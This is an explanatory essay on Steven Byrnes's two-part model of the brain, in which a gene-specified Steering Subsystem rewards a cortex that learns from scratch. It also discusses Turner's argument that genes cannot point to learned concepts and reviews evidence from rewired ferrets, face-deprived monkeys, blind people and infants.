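# The Steering Subsystem and Learning Subsystem model of human motivation

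## Two parts of the brain: one that learns and one that steers

The Steering Subsystem and Learning Subsystem model is a theory of where human wants come from. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has developed it since about 2020, mostly in online posts. It tries to explain ordinary wants such as the desire for colleagues' respect, which people can feel wretched for days after losing. This desire is puzzling because no gene encodes "colleague" or "respect". Each person learns those concepts during life, and the genome cannot fix in advance which neurons will represent them. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, who works between neuroscience and AI, imagines feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. Some built-in circuit presumably makes that moment unpleasant, yet no built-in circuit represents a scientist.

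Byrnes proposes that the brain has two parts with different jobs. The large part, the Learning Subsystem, begins life without useful content and builds up everything a person knows, including what a colleague is. The small part, the Steering Subsystem, holds circuits that the genes specify directly, and it sends the signals that make some things feel good and others bad. Some circuits in the Learning Subsystem learn to predict the Steering Subsystem's own signals, such as pain or a jolt of arousal. After that, a thought about a colleague can set off those predictions and the built-in circuits can react to them, so the genes don't have to specify what a colleague is. The two-part division draws on a good deal of existing neuroscience, though neuroscientists disagree about it. The account of social feelings that Byrnes builds on it is a hypothesis, and mostly his own.

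### Reward, and learning from scratch

The model's main ideas come from machine learning, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, the reward, which is high if things went well and low or negative if they went badly. It then adjusts itself so that whatever led to high reward becomes more likely. The reward function is the rule that turns a situation into that number. For a chess program, it might return +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

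A programmer can change either the learning algorithm or the reward function without changing the other. Byrnes points out in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (2022) that the same algorithm can become very good at chess or Go, depending on the reward and data it receives. Without any reward, it doesn't become good at anything. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that would keep producing random outputs forever if its reward function always returned zero.

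The other borrowed idea is learning from scratch. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), Byrnes says that a system learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful than chance, and become useful only through learning. A neural network that starts with random connection strengths fits the definition. So does a blank flash drive, which holds nothing useful until someone writes data to it.

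"Learning from scratch" is a weaker claim than "blank slate", a phrase Byrnes used at first and later dropped. A system that learns from scratch starts without content, but it can have a great deal else built in: the learning rule, the rule for producing outputs, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Byrnes would still count the cortex as learning from scratch if 50,000 patches of it each used a different learning algorithm.

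Learning also doesn't have to come from teachers or the outside world. Suppose a bird's brainstem can recognise a good song from birth but doesn't encode how to sing one. The bird could learn to sing by trial and error. People would call the resulting behaviour innate, even though a learning algorithm produced it.

### Which areas learn and which steer

Byrnes's central hypothesis is that the human brain contains both kinds of machinery, in different anatomical regions. The cortex (the folded outer sheet), the striatum (a group of structures beneath it) and the cerebellum (at the back of the head) learn from scratch. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, does not, and neither does the hypothalamus, a small structure above it that regulates things like hunger and body temperature.

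| | Learning Subsystem | Steering Subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | Cortex, including the hippocampus; striatum, including the caudate, putamen and nucleus accumbens; amygdala (part cortex, part striatum); cerebellum | Hypothalamus and brainstem; also the habenula, the pineal gland and parts of the pallidum |
| Share of human brain volume | Over 90% (cortex and striatum about 80%, cerebellum about 10%) | Under 10% |
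| At birth | Little or no useful output | Active and useful |
| What experience changes | Billions or trillions of adjustable values | A few special-purpose ones |

Until July 2024, Byrnes put the Learning Subsystem's share of the brain at 96%. He then stopped counting the pallidum, parts of which he now regards as an extension of the brainstem, and the thalamus, which works closely with the cortex but also does other things. He also expects small exceptions, such as a little cluster of cells that lies within one subsystem's regions but belongs to the other.

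The Steering Subsystem also changes with experience (last row of the table). Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won. The circuit keeps something like a running tally, and nobody would expect a larger version of it to learn to recognise faces.

Byrnes compares the rest of the Steering Subsystem to what software engineers call "business logic", code that carries out specific real-world requirements. His invented example is a corporate tax program that attaches two particular forms if the state is California or Texas, and another if the ledger comes to $500,000 or more. No general principle yields such rules, so somebody has to write each one down. He thinks the genome has to contain similar rules. One specifies which muscles to contract and which hormones to release in order to vomit. Another produces goosebumps in the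 cold. When the body is under-nourished, others produce hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, slow growth and fertility, and dull the sense of pain.

If that is right, the steering regions should have an unusual number of special-purpose parts, and there is some evidence that they do. Marblestone points to a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The finding fits the model well, but it is indirect evidence, because a count of cell types doesn't show what the circuits compute, let alone whether the cortex starts out empty.

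The Steering Subsystem sends the Learning Subsystem rewards, error signals that train its predictions, and control signals that alter its settings. It receives the Learning Subsystem's outputs, including predictions. The Steering Subsystem can also act without the Learning Subsystem's help, which makes sense for anything that has to work from birth or that an animal must never get wrong.

Rewards are also Byrnes's main explanation for the differences between species. He thinks the squirrel cortex and the human cortex run vaguely similar algorithms but learn different behaviors because they receive different rewards. The human brainstem might send a reward for achieving high social status, while the squirrel's sends one for burying nuts in the autumn. Byrnes calls this oversimplified, and it leaves out how the human brainstem would detect status. A built-in circuit could conceivably detect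 the burying of a nut, but high status is harder to detect because it has no particular look or smell and takes a different form in a law firm than in a school playground.

Marblestone argues that direct rewards for survival and reproduction would come far too late. An animal that learned only from dying, or from failing to mate, would never get to use the lesson. So natural selection has favoured intermediate rewards, such as those for food and warmth. It has also favoured rewards for play and exploration, which do a young animal little immediate good but teach it skills it will need later.

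### Why each sense needs two processors

The Steering Subsystem has its own senses, which it needs because a reward circuit can only respond to what it can detect. Visual signals go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. Taste has one area in the cortex and another in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Smells reach several learning areas, and Byrnes thinks they also reach the Steering Subsystem through an obscure separate pathway.

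The neuroscientist David Linden, in his book *The Accidental Mind*, treats this doubling as a prime example of clumsy design, the result of evolution's lack of foresight. Byrnes disagrees, and uses the mouse as an example. A dark blob expanding in the upper part of a mouse's visual field often means that a bird is diving at it. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects such blobs and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run. The visual cortex is a much more powerful visual system, but the genes could not have used it for this purpose, because it learns from scratch. It may or may not come to represent expanding dark blobs. Even if it does, the neurons that represent them may differ from mouse to mouse, so the genes have no fixed place to attach the running circuit. In the superior colliculus, the genes build the detector themselves, so they can connect it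 to the running circuit.

The learned processor, by contrast, is useful because many patterns worth recognizing, such as the smell of one individual tree, are too specific for evolution to have anticipated. Only a system that can learn arbitrary patterns within a lifetime can use them.

Byrnes would design a machine with two sensory systems. His argument depends on the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Someone who believes the cortex has innate detectors could accept all the anatomy and still agree with Linden.

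The built-in processor can also help to train the learned one. In *My computational framework for the brain*, a post from September 2020, Byrnes describes how this might work for faces. The midbrain has a crude built-in face detector. When the detector finds a face, the midbrain turns the eyes towards it, which gives the cortex a lot of practice at modelling faces. Alternatively, the midbrain could send a reward whenever a face is in view, and the cortex would learn how to find more of them. Evidence from newborns suggests that something in the brainstem draws their attention to faces. This method works for anything with a reliable sensory signature, so snakes, sudden heights and sweet tastes are candidates, but a colleague's respect is not.

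### Innate drives and explicit goals

Byrnes uses "innate drive" for a component of the brain's reward function, a gene-specified circuit that makes some situation rewarding or aversive in itself. Other researchers call this a "primary reward". Two examples are that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good. "I want to get out of debt", by contrast, is an explicit goal, which depends on concepts that exist only in the Learning Subsystem.

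The 2020 post illustrates the difficulty with someone who has just lost a big bet and can't repay the loan shark. The hypothalamus and brainstem ought to be sending negative rewards, but they contain no concept of a bet, a debt or a loan shark. According to the model, the person's misery has to come from learned knowledge of what debt leads to, connected at some point to an innate drive. Much of the theory is about where and how the two connect.

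The two are easy to confuse when the same word is used for both. An "altruism-related drive", in Byrnes's usage, is some circuit that helps explain why people often find kind acts motivating. It isn't the dictionary concept of altruism, and he expects no neat match between circuits and English words for emotions. The same behaviour can also come from either an innate drive or learning. Curiosity may be an innate drive, but an agent without that drive might still look for surprises if it had learned that they tend to be useful.

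Byrnes goes further, arguing that all motivations, even noble ones, ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem. Part of his case is a regress. If you tell someone he ought to put pebbles in his ears, he will ask why. Any answer invites another "why", until the chain reaches something he finds motivating in its own right. This shows that something has to be motivating in itself, and the MuZero example shows the same for machines, but neither shows that the source of that motivation is in the hypothalamus.

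There is evidence from rodents that social drives are located where the model puts them, in the hypothalamus. Researchers have found small groups of cells there that orchestrate aggression, and Byrnes says they have had just as much success with parenting and sociability. Marblestone describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified hypothalamic circuits in mice behind an unpleasant state, something like loneliness, that drives an isolated animal to seek company. Byrnes openly makes a large extrapolation from such findings to a human desire for justice. He also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that no set of statements about what is the case implies what ought to be. By this principle, a cortex that only learned to predict its inputs would have no basis for judging what ought to be. Byrnes admits that not everyone accepts the law.

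### Where the idea came from

Byrnes says the two-part picture is not original to him. One precursor, *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016), proposed that the brain optimises cost functions, as machine-learning systems do. A cost function is a measure of error or failure that learning serves to reduce, so it acts much like a reward with the sign flipped. On this proposal, the brain has many cost functions, which vary between areas and change as a child develops, within an architecture suited to the problems an animal faces.

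Marblestone and colleagues argued for varied cost functions because a generic learning algorithm, however powerful, would not necessarily learn the particular things people need in the order they need them. A well-chosen sequence of cost functions could guide that learning. For example, a brain area might first learn to detect faces from a crude cue, two dots above a line, and then learn to tell expressions apart. Their paper allowed a brain area to generate its own cost function or get one from any other area, and did not divide the brain in two. Byrnes puts the ultimate source of reward in one small region.

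Jeff Hawkins, a handheld-computer entrepreneur who founded a neuroscience institute, divides the brain in two in the first chapter of *A Thousand Brains*, "Old Brain—New Brain". The new brain is the neocortex, the large six-layered part of the cortex found in mammals, and the old brain is the part it wraps around. Byrnes credits Hawkins's writings with pushing him towards his own view, but they disagree about where the better human motives come from. Hawkins writes that the neocortex by itself has no goals or values. Elsewhere in the book, he describes "we" as the intelligent model in the neocortex, planning a better future while the brutish old brain threatens to ruin it. Byrnes objects that these claims contradict each other, because if the neocortex has no goals, the wish for a better future must also come from the old brain.

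The closest match he has found in the literature is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, a 2017 book by Ellis and Solms. It separates "hard-wired" from "soft-wired" parts of the brain along a similar border and argues that the neocortex cannot contain any innate cognitive modules.

Byrnes's early posts, such as *Inner alignment in the brain*, used the labels "neocortex" and "subcortex". He first put the amygdala in the subcortex and later moved it to the learning side. He used the names Learning Subsystem and Steering Subsystem in the fifteen-post series he published between early 2022 and May of that year, which is now also a preprint. His January 2026 revision of the series kept the basic division but added a survey of who agrees with him and a fuller defence of the claim that wishes for friendship and justice start in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

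Marblestone has since restated the model for a wider audience in an essay in Asterisk. He calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis, but says the theory is "far from validated in its details" and thinks that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

### The triune brain objection

This model may remind readers of the "triune brain" from popular psychology, a theory that is still popular outside neuroscience but has a very poor reputation inside it. Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan developed and popularised it in the 1960s and 1970s. It divides the brain into three layers that supposedly evolved one on top of another: a reptilian brain, made up of the brainstem and basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum); a limbic system of amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus; and an outer neocortex, which the theory treats as the seat of intelligence. These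 groupings make little sense by function or by embryology, and the evolutionary story is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers.

Byrnes agrees with all of this ("rubbish" is his word) and admits the resemblance, but says he can keep a two-part division and drop everything that was wrong with the three-part one. For one thing, he draws the boundaries differently. He moves the striatum from MacLean's reptilian brain to the Learning Subsystem, and he separates the amygdala and hypothalamus, which MacLean grouped together.

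He thinks the first vertebrates already had a simple learning system, with a simple brainstem and hypothalamus to steer it, and that both have grown more elaborate since. The arrangement may be older still. Fruit flies have a learning centre called the mushroom body, which seems to share an evolutionary origin with the cortex, although the last common ancestor of flies and humans lived some 700 million years ago. Smell signals in the fly go both to the mushroom body and to a second structure, the lateral horn, as one would expect from the argument about two processors.

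On this account, the relative size of the two subsystems did change. Byrnes gives figures for the telencephalon, the division of the brain that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum. It takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He concludes that flexible, recognisably intelligent behaviour needs a very large Learning Subsystem. Parrots have no neocortex, only the related structure that birds and lizards share, yet their percentage is close to that of chimpanzees. This is a problem for any theory in which a new mammalian layer brought intelligence, but it fits Byrnes's version well. However, the percentages don't show how the telencephalon gets its content, since one full of innate modules could be just as large.

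## Why genes cannot point to a learned concept

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised in 2025), Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, who says something about politics that seems to imply you are stupid, and it stings. He thinks people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired, and that the circuit behind it is in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But your brain represents Rita, her remark and the implied insult only as patterns of firing in the cortex, built up over your lifetime, and those patterns somehow have to set off the circuit.

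Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. The "symbols" are the concepts in a person's learned model of the world. That model is a huge store of patterns, and they have no labels that a built-in circuit could read. Something has to connect the right patterns to the right reaction.

The genes can't wire the Rita neurons to the circuit, because they can't specify which neurons those will be. Learning alone doesn't explain the connection either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that marks its answers as right or wrong. To produce that signal, some other part of the brain would first have to detect the insult.

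### The argument in steps

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, generalized this difficulty in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He starts with programmers who want to build an AI that values trees, and who plan to write a function that examines the AI's internal state and counts how many trees it believes there are. They can't write this function before training because, although the AI may well learn a concept of "tree" much like ours, nobody knows yet which of its circuits will hold that concept or how they will encode it. The same obstacle applies to genes, which have to specify the brain's circuits before the brain has learned anything.

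The argument has four steps:

1. Concepts such as "death" and "high status" are patterns that each person learns, mostly in the cortex.
2. The genes cannot fix in advance which neurons will hold a given concept.
3. To wire a concept directly to a built-in reaction, the genes would have to specify which neurons to connect.
4. So the genes cannot wire "death" or "high status" directly to a reaction such as fear or envy.

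If Turner is right, no gene-built circuit detects that someone is thinking about their family or about cheating on a partner, or that they have already sunk money into a failing project. Many human values and biases then couldn't be hardcoded, and would have to grow out of simpler things that genes can specify, such as learning rules, large-scale wiring and reward circuits that respond to the senses. He accepts that a detector for cute faces could be built in, because it could take its input directly from the eye.

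He also accepts that genes indirectly shape the whole adult brain, much as programmers shape a network by choosing its training data. So the argument is compatible with values being partly heritable. It only rules out a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person has a particular thought.

Turner first estimated a 4% chance that the genes have access to several interesting mental events. He raised it to 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, then cut it to 3% after reading an old critique of the concept of "innate" behaviour. He based these estimates on his own judgment rather than on data.

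### Rewired ferrets and monkeys that saw no faces

Experiments can test the first step most directly, and the classic test used ferrets. On the first day of a ferret's life, surgeons can divert nerve fibres from the eye into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sounds to the auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, describe how the auditory cortex, which the surgeons never touched, starts responding to light as the animal grows up. Patches of it respond to lines at particular angles, as patches of the visual cortex normally do, and the sideways connections between its neurons come to look like those of visual cortex.

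It was still possible that the ferrets experienced the light as a strange kind of noise. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested this in 2000, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go left when a light appeared to the normal side and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. A ferret that experienced it as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped responding to the light but still responded to sounds. The rewired pathway also let them tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

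Makin and Krakauer accept these results but deny that the auditory cortex took on a new function. They argue that any sensory area detects when a signal has arrived, and that the left-or-right test didn't require the ferrets to use their new map of line angles. They think an inherited blueprint limits what each area of cortex can do at every age.

This mostly fits Byrnes's view. If sensory areas all process their input in much the same way, then what an area comes to represent depends on the input it gets. That is close to Byrnes's own argument from "cortical uniformity", the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs a roughly similar algorithm. Adult cortex handles vision, language and planning, and he can't see how one algorithm could do such different jobs unless each part had learned its own job. The blueprint is harder for him to explain where it seems to include content. Makin and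 Krakauer say that the map of the body in the sensory and motor cortex is largely in place by birth. Byrnes would have to count that map as large-scale wiring, or as something learned in the womb.

The ferret results are also little evidence about concepts, since the primary auditory cortex is one of the first stages of processing. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues tested something a bit closer to a concept. Adult macaques have several small patches of cortex, low on the side of the brain, that respond more to faces than to other objects. The patches are in nearly the same places in every animal, which led many researchers to think they were innate.

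The researchers raised three macaques by hand without letting them see a face. The staff wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys, although the infants could still hear and smell them. The infants had toys, daily play and furry surrogates that moved when the infants did, and after the experiment they joined normal social groups. Four other macaques grew up seeing faces as usual. The researchers scanned all seven monkeys as the animals looked at pictures.

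By 200 days of age, the normally raised monkeys had robust face patches, usually four or five. In the three face-deprived monkeys, face responses were weak, inconsistent or missing. Excluding spots that responded more strongly to objects, the average correlation between the pattern of face responses in one session and the next was 0.72 in the normal monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived ones. The deprivation didn't simply damage their vision, since they still had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in about the usual places. Their hand patches were larger than those of the normal monkeys, averaging 311 voxels against 202 (a voxel is one of the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain).

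Three monkeys is a small sample, and as Arcaro and colleagues acknowledge, monkeys might need to see faces to keep their face patches, not to form them. An innate patch that withered without use would produce the same scans. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) scanned monkeys from one month to two years of age and found that face patches emerged over the first year. This makes withering less likely, because there was apparently no finished patch at birth. A genetic programme could still switch on late, as puberty does, and need visual input to complete. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review of the work, the deprived monkeys' face regions never became as strong as normal ones, even after the monkeys started seeing faces.

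A map present at birth can explain why face patches develop in the same places even though nobody is born with them. Newborn macaques already have a map of the visual field across their visual cortex, with some areas devoted to the centre of gaze and others to the edges. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces keep activating the same part of the map. In *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network*, Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone (2019) argue that face areas develop by the same rules as the rest of the cortex. Reading supports their argument, because readers also develop a patch for printed text in a predictable place, and writing is far too recent for evolution to have built a detector for it.

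In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The network could still categorise faces and tell them apart without significant deficits, and it developed units that preferred faces, though less exclusively than usual. So a face-selective area doesn't have to come from innate knowledge of faces. But if a network can develop one without seeing any faces, lack of experience may not fully explain why the monkeys didn't.

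### Face areas in blind people and infants

The best-known counterevidence comes from people born blind. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of blind participants as they handled 3D-printed objects. Faces produced a stronger response than other objects in the lateral fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain where sighted people have a face area. Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain* reports a follow-up in which seven of the participants listened to sounds, and the same region responded more to laughing and chewing than to other noises. Nancy Kanwisher, the study's senior author, told MIT News that "visual input is not necessary to develop this particular patch", though she thinks it probably plays a role in sighted people.

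Two other teams found something similar using devices that turn shapes into sounds. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022) trained adults born blind to recognise faces this way. After training, the participants' fusiform gyrus responded more to the trained faces than to other categories. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023) got a similar result with schematic faces in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*.

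None of this shows that the face area starts out with content. A blind adult has spent decades touching faces, at least their own, and hearing the sounds that faces make, so a system that learns from scratch would have had plenty to learn from. The location is harder to explain, because the centre-of-gaze account can't apply to someone who has never seen, yet the area turned up where it does in sighted people. Murty and colleagues suggest that long-range connections to other parts of the brain determine where it forms. Byrnes can accept that, because his definition of learning from scratch lets the genes specify large-scale wiring. But the consistent location matters for the second step of Turner's argument, because it makes at least one learned category easier to find.

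Infants have had less time to learn. In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found face-selective cortical responses in combined scans of 65 babies, aged 2.6 to 9.6 months, who watched films of faces, bodies, objects and scenes.

Other studies found the change at a later age or not at all. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* (2017) found no region that responded more to faces than to objects, in a test of only six infants. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (2024) used EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, and found face responses only after four months. Its youngest group had 17 babies. *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* (Rekow, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for babies under four months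 as mixed, especially when the pictures flash past quickly.

Brain responses to places seem to develop in the same way as responses to faces. According to *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026), babies of two to nine months have cortex that responds selectively to scenes before they have experience navigating on their own. This is evidence against the idea that babies learn about scenes by crawling through them, but they could have learned from seeing the rooms they were carried through.

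Byrnes answers all such findings by saying that babies learn fast and start early. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he points out that even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds of experience, and that some learning may happen before birth. This is fair, but it makes his hypothesis hard to refute with evidence from infants of any age. The best test would be to look for a newborn whose cortex already does something useful that it couldn't have learned in the womb.

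A study by Buiatti and colleagues comes closest to that. According to *Face detection mechanisms* (2024), they recorded EEG from babies one to four days old and found a distinct response to face-like patterns, which they traced partly to the cortex. The review adds that EEG gives only an approximate location. *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth* measured blood oxygen in newborns' brains and found a cortical response to a moving face but none to a moving arm. However, the response was stronger in babies a few hours older, so brief experience of looking at people may have produced it.

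Byrnes claims that the cortex's outputs are useless at first. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. If they are right, a newborn's cortex might respond to a face while the brainstem turns the newborn towards it. That would be consistent with Byrnes's claim about behaviour, but a reliable cortical response to faces at birth would still be awkward for his argument, because genes could in principle connect a circuit to it.

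The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues more broadly that infants have innate "core knowledge" of a few domains, such as objects, number, places and other agents. Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things. For instance, babies a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, as if this surprised them.

Byrnes asks whether any such finding is sound, whether the baby could have learned the behaviour, and which part of the brain produces it. As a caution, he cites the claim that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues. Two respected books present it as fact, but researchers have argued about it for decades. Newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may do it whenever something interests them. This doesn't refute Spelke, whose case doesn't depend on tongue copying. But looking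 times alone aren't enough to determine whether an expectation is innate, or which part of the brain holds it.

### Detectors below the cortex

If the cortex starts out useless, anything useful that a newborn animal does must come from somewhere else. The mouse's escape from diving birds is a clear example. In 2013, Yilmaz and Meister reported that laboratory mice run for shelter or freeze when a dark disc expands on a screen above them. These mice have no experience of hawks, so they can't have learned the response from being attacked. The behaviour alone doesn't prove that Byrnes's brainstem circuit is responsible, because a mouse with an intact brain could be using another part of it.

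Human newborns seem to have something similar for faces. In 1991, Johnson, Morton and colleagues reported that newborns turned further to follow a simple face-like pattern than a scrambled version of it. Morton and Johnson concluded that structures below the cortex mainly control what newborns do, and that the cortex learns about faces later. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* describes a proposed fast route for faces through the superior colliculus, the pulvinar (part of the thalamus) and the amygdala. Newly hatched chicks also prefer face-like patterns and things that move by themselves. The amygdala's place in the proposed route is a difficulty for Byrnes, who now assigns it to the Learning Subsystem. On his account, the part of the route that works at birth would have to exclude the amygdala.

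Researchers disagree about whether the preference for faces is innate. Arcaro and colleagues tracked monkeys' gaze and found that normally raised monkeys looked at faces more than at other things even before they had face patches, while face-deprived monkeys did not. They concluded that looking at faces has to be learned. *Face processing in animal models* reviews experiments with the opposite result. Japanese macaques still preferred both monkey and human faces after several months without seeing any, and three-week-old rhesus macaques with no experience of faces also seemed to have a rough representation of them. An innate preference might fade after long enough without faces, which would explain why Arcaro's face-deprived monkeys lacked it, but the Japanese macaques kept theirs for months.

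Researchers also disagree about how specific the face detector is. Some accept that newborns' interest in faces starts below the cortex but doubt that it requires a template of a face. A general bias towards patterns with more detail in the upper half might be enough. This would be compatible with Byrnes's model, since even a crude bias would give the cortex practice with faces. The evidence for built-in detectors is strong for the expanding disc and fairly good for faces, but no one has found one for a learned concept such as being thought stupid.

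### Could the genes find a concept anyway?

Even if people learn their concepts from scratch, there might be a way for the genes to locate those concepts afterwards. A commenter on Turner's post suggested that this could be done by example. Suppose the genes stored a few compressed pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, some mechanism could find the neuron that responded most strongly to those pictures and connect it to a reaction. The genes wouldn't need to encode an exact definition of a tree, because a rough indication would pick out the right neuron.

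The same reader thought this could work for death, which follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and makes others unable to act. Clues like these might be enough to single out the concept. As evidence, the reader pointed out that very small children, who haven't formed the concept yet, put themselves in danger with no apparent fear.

Turner replied that such a mechanism was possible but unlikely, and gave a 4–8% chance that methods of this sort explain a significant share of human mental events. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from children. Adults often have to tell them that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep, which would be strange if a built-in fear attached itself to the concept as soon as it formed. People could also come to fear death simply because it would cost them everything else they care about. I find the second commenter's explanation simpler, 

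since it needs no search mechanism, and nobody in the exchange pointed to a circuit that could carry out the search.

Pointing by example does seem to work in a simpler case. A gosling learns to follow whatever salient object it sees about 13 to 16 hours after hatching, which is nearly always its mother but can be a boot or a box. In Byrnes's sketch of how this might work, the gosling's midbrain has a crude detector for mother-like objects. When the detector fires during those few hours, it trains a learned recogniser to respond to whatever is in view. The training then stops for good. The genes fix where the recogniser sends its output, so built-in circuits can use it without searching the rest of the brain. Byrnes says he hasn't read enough of the literature to know whether this is correct. Even if it is, the method needs a built-in detector to supply the examples, and it's hard to see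 what would supply them for "high status".

Turner disputes another suggestion, that genes could locate concepts because they form in predictable places. Basic sensations, such as heat on the elbow, do arrive in predictable places, and if related concepts always formed at similar distances from one another, the locations of other concepts would be predictable too. But Turner argues that people born blind have dramatically different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in a blind person's brain, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does.

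That answer is weaker if at least some categories have predictable places in the brain, and they do. In Murty's results, blind people's face area was in its usual place. Kamps, Hendrix and colleagues (2020) found in *Connectivity at the origins of domain specificity* that in newborns, activity is already linked between the regions that will later specialise in faces, and likewise between those that will specialise in scenes.

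A better reply for Turner is that these places are too coarse. A circuit connected to the whole face area could detect that a face is present, but the superior colliculus can probably do that already. To distinguish Rita's admiration from her contempt, the circuit would have to detect the pattern of firing among particular neurons, and that pattern depends on what the person has learned about Rita.

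The most radical objection is that the cortex contains evolved modules, so some concepts are innate. Byrnes thinks Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably object to his view on these grounds. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex starts life like a partly trained network.

Byrnes replies partly by pointing to granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many different combinations before passing them on. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion of them, and many areas of the cortex have them in a main input layer. Byrnes thinks these cells connect to nearby inputs at random, because a genome of under a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection. If so, the next stage can't make use of the mixed signals until it has learned what they carry.

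The argument is clever, but its best experimental support comes from fruit flies, where genetically identical animals have different connections in the equivalent cells. Byrnes says he isn't sure whether the same is true of vertebrates. The argument also doesn't rule out a module in a part of the cortex that gets its input some other way. His confidence comes mostly from years of assuming learning from scratch and finding good explanations of other facts. That is some evidence, but a person can also find satisfying explanations within a mistaken framework.

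A different commenter on Turner's post thought the problem was overstated. The commenter argued that circuits for controlling the body evolved long before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off the old fear responses, so genes can act on the thought through the body. Turner asked what evidence there was that this works for abstract concepts. The suggestion is close to Byrnes's solution, in which learned predictors of built-in signals send their output to the Steering Subsystem. It doesn't refute the argument, because the genes still don't specify which neurons hold the concept.

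### If only part of the cortex learns from scratch

Turner treats learning from scratch in the cortex as sufficient for his conclusion, but not necessary. If the cortex doesn't learn from scratch, how much of the conclusion holds depends on the concept. No theory of evolved modules includes an inborn concept of Rita, a loan shark or a law firm. People have to learn these concepts under any theory, and the genes can't specify which neurons will represent them.

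The argument is weaker for older and more universal concepts. If the cortex had an innate module for dead bodies, or for who dominates whom, the genes could wire that module to fear or deference, and Turner would have to take death and status off his list. His strong claim that the genes have access to hardly any interesting mental events therefore depends on how much of the cortex learns from scratch, which the experiments on faces don't settle.

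But a module of this kind would have the same problem. An innate dominance detector might respond to a large, loud rival who stands his ground, but it would respond to a quiet professor whose papers everyone cites only if learned knowledge about papers and professors could reach its input. The genes cannot specify that connection, just as they cannot specify a direct one from the concept of the professor to the feeling of deference.

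People plainly react to insults and reputations, so if learned concepts had no way to reach built-in circuits, learning from scratch would have to be false. Byrnes admits that this conclusion is possible, but he doesn't think it's right. To avoid it, he needs a mechanism that connects learned concepts to built-in circuits without any gene specifying what the concept is or where to find it.

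## How built-in signals train learned predictions

Suppose a golf ball tends to hit you in the face half a second after someone shouts "Fore!" You will soon start to flinch involuntarily at the shout. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*, Byrnes attributes the flinch to a short-term predictor, a learned circuit that produces a signal a fraction of a second before it would otherwise arrive.

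A short-term predictor has three connections to the rest of the brain:

- The context is the information it can use. This includes sights and sounds, and also whatever the cortex currently represents, such as the fact that you are playing golf.
- The output is its prediction, which in this case makes you flinch.
- The supervisor is the signal it learns to predict, here an innate one that reports a blow to the face. It arrives slightly later and shows what the output should have been.

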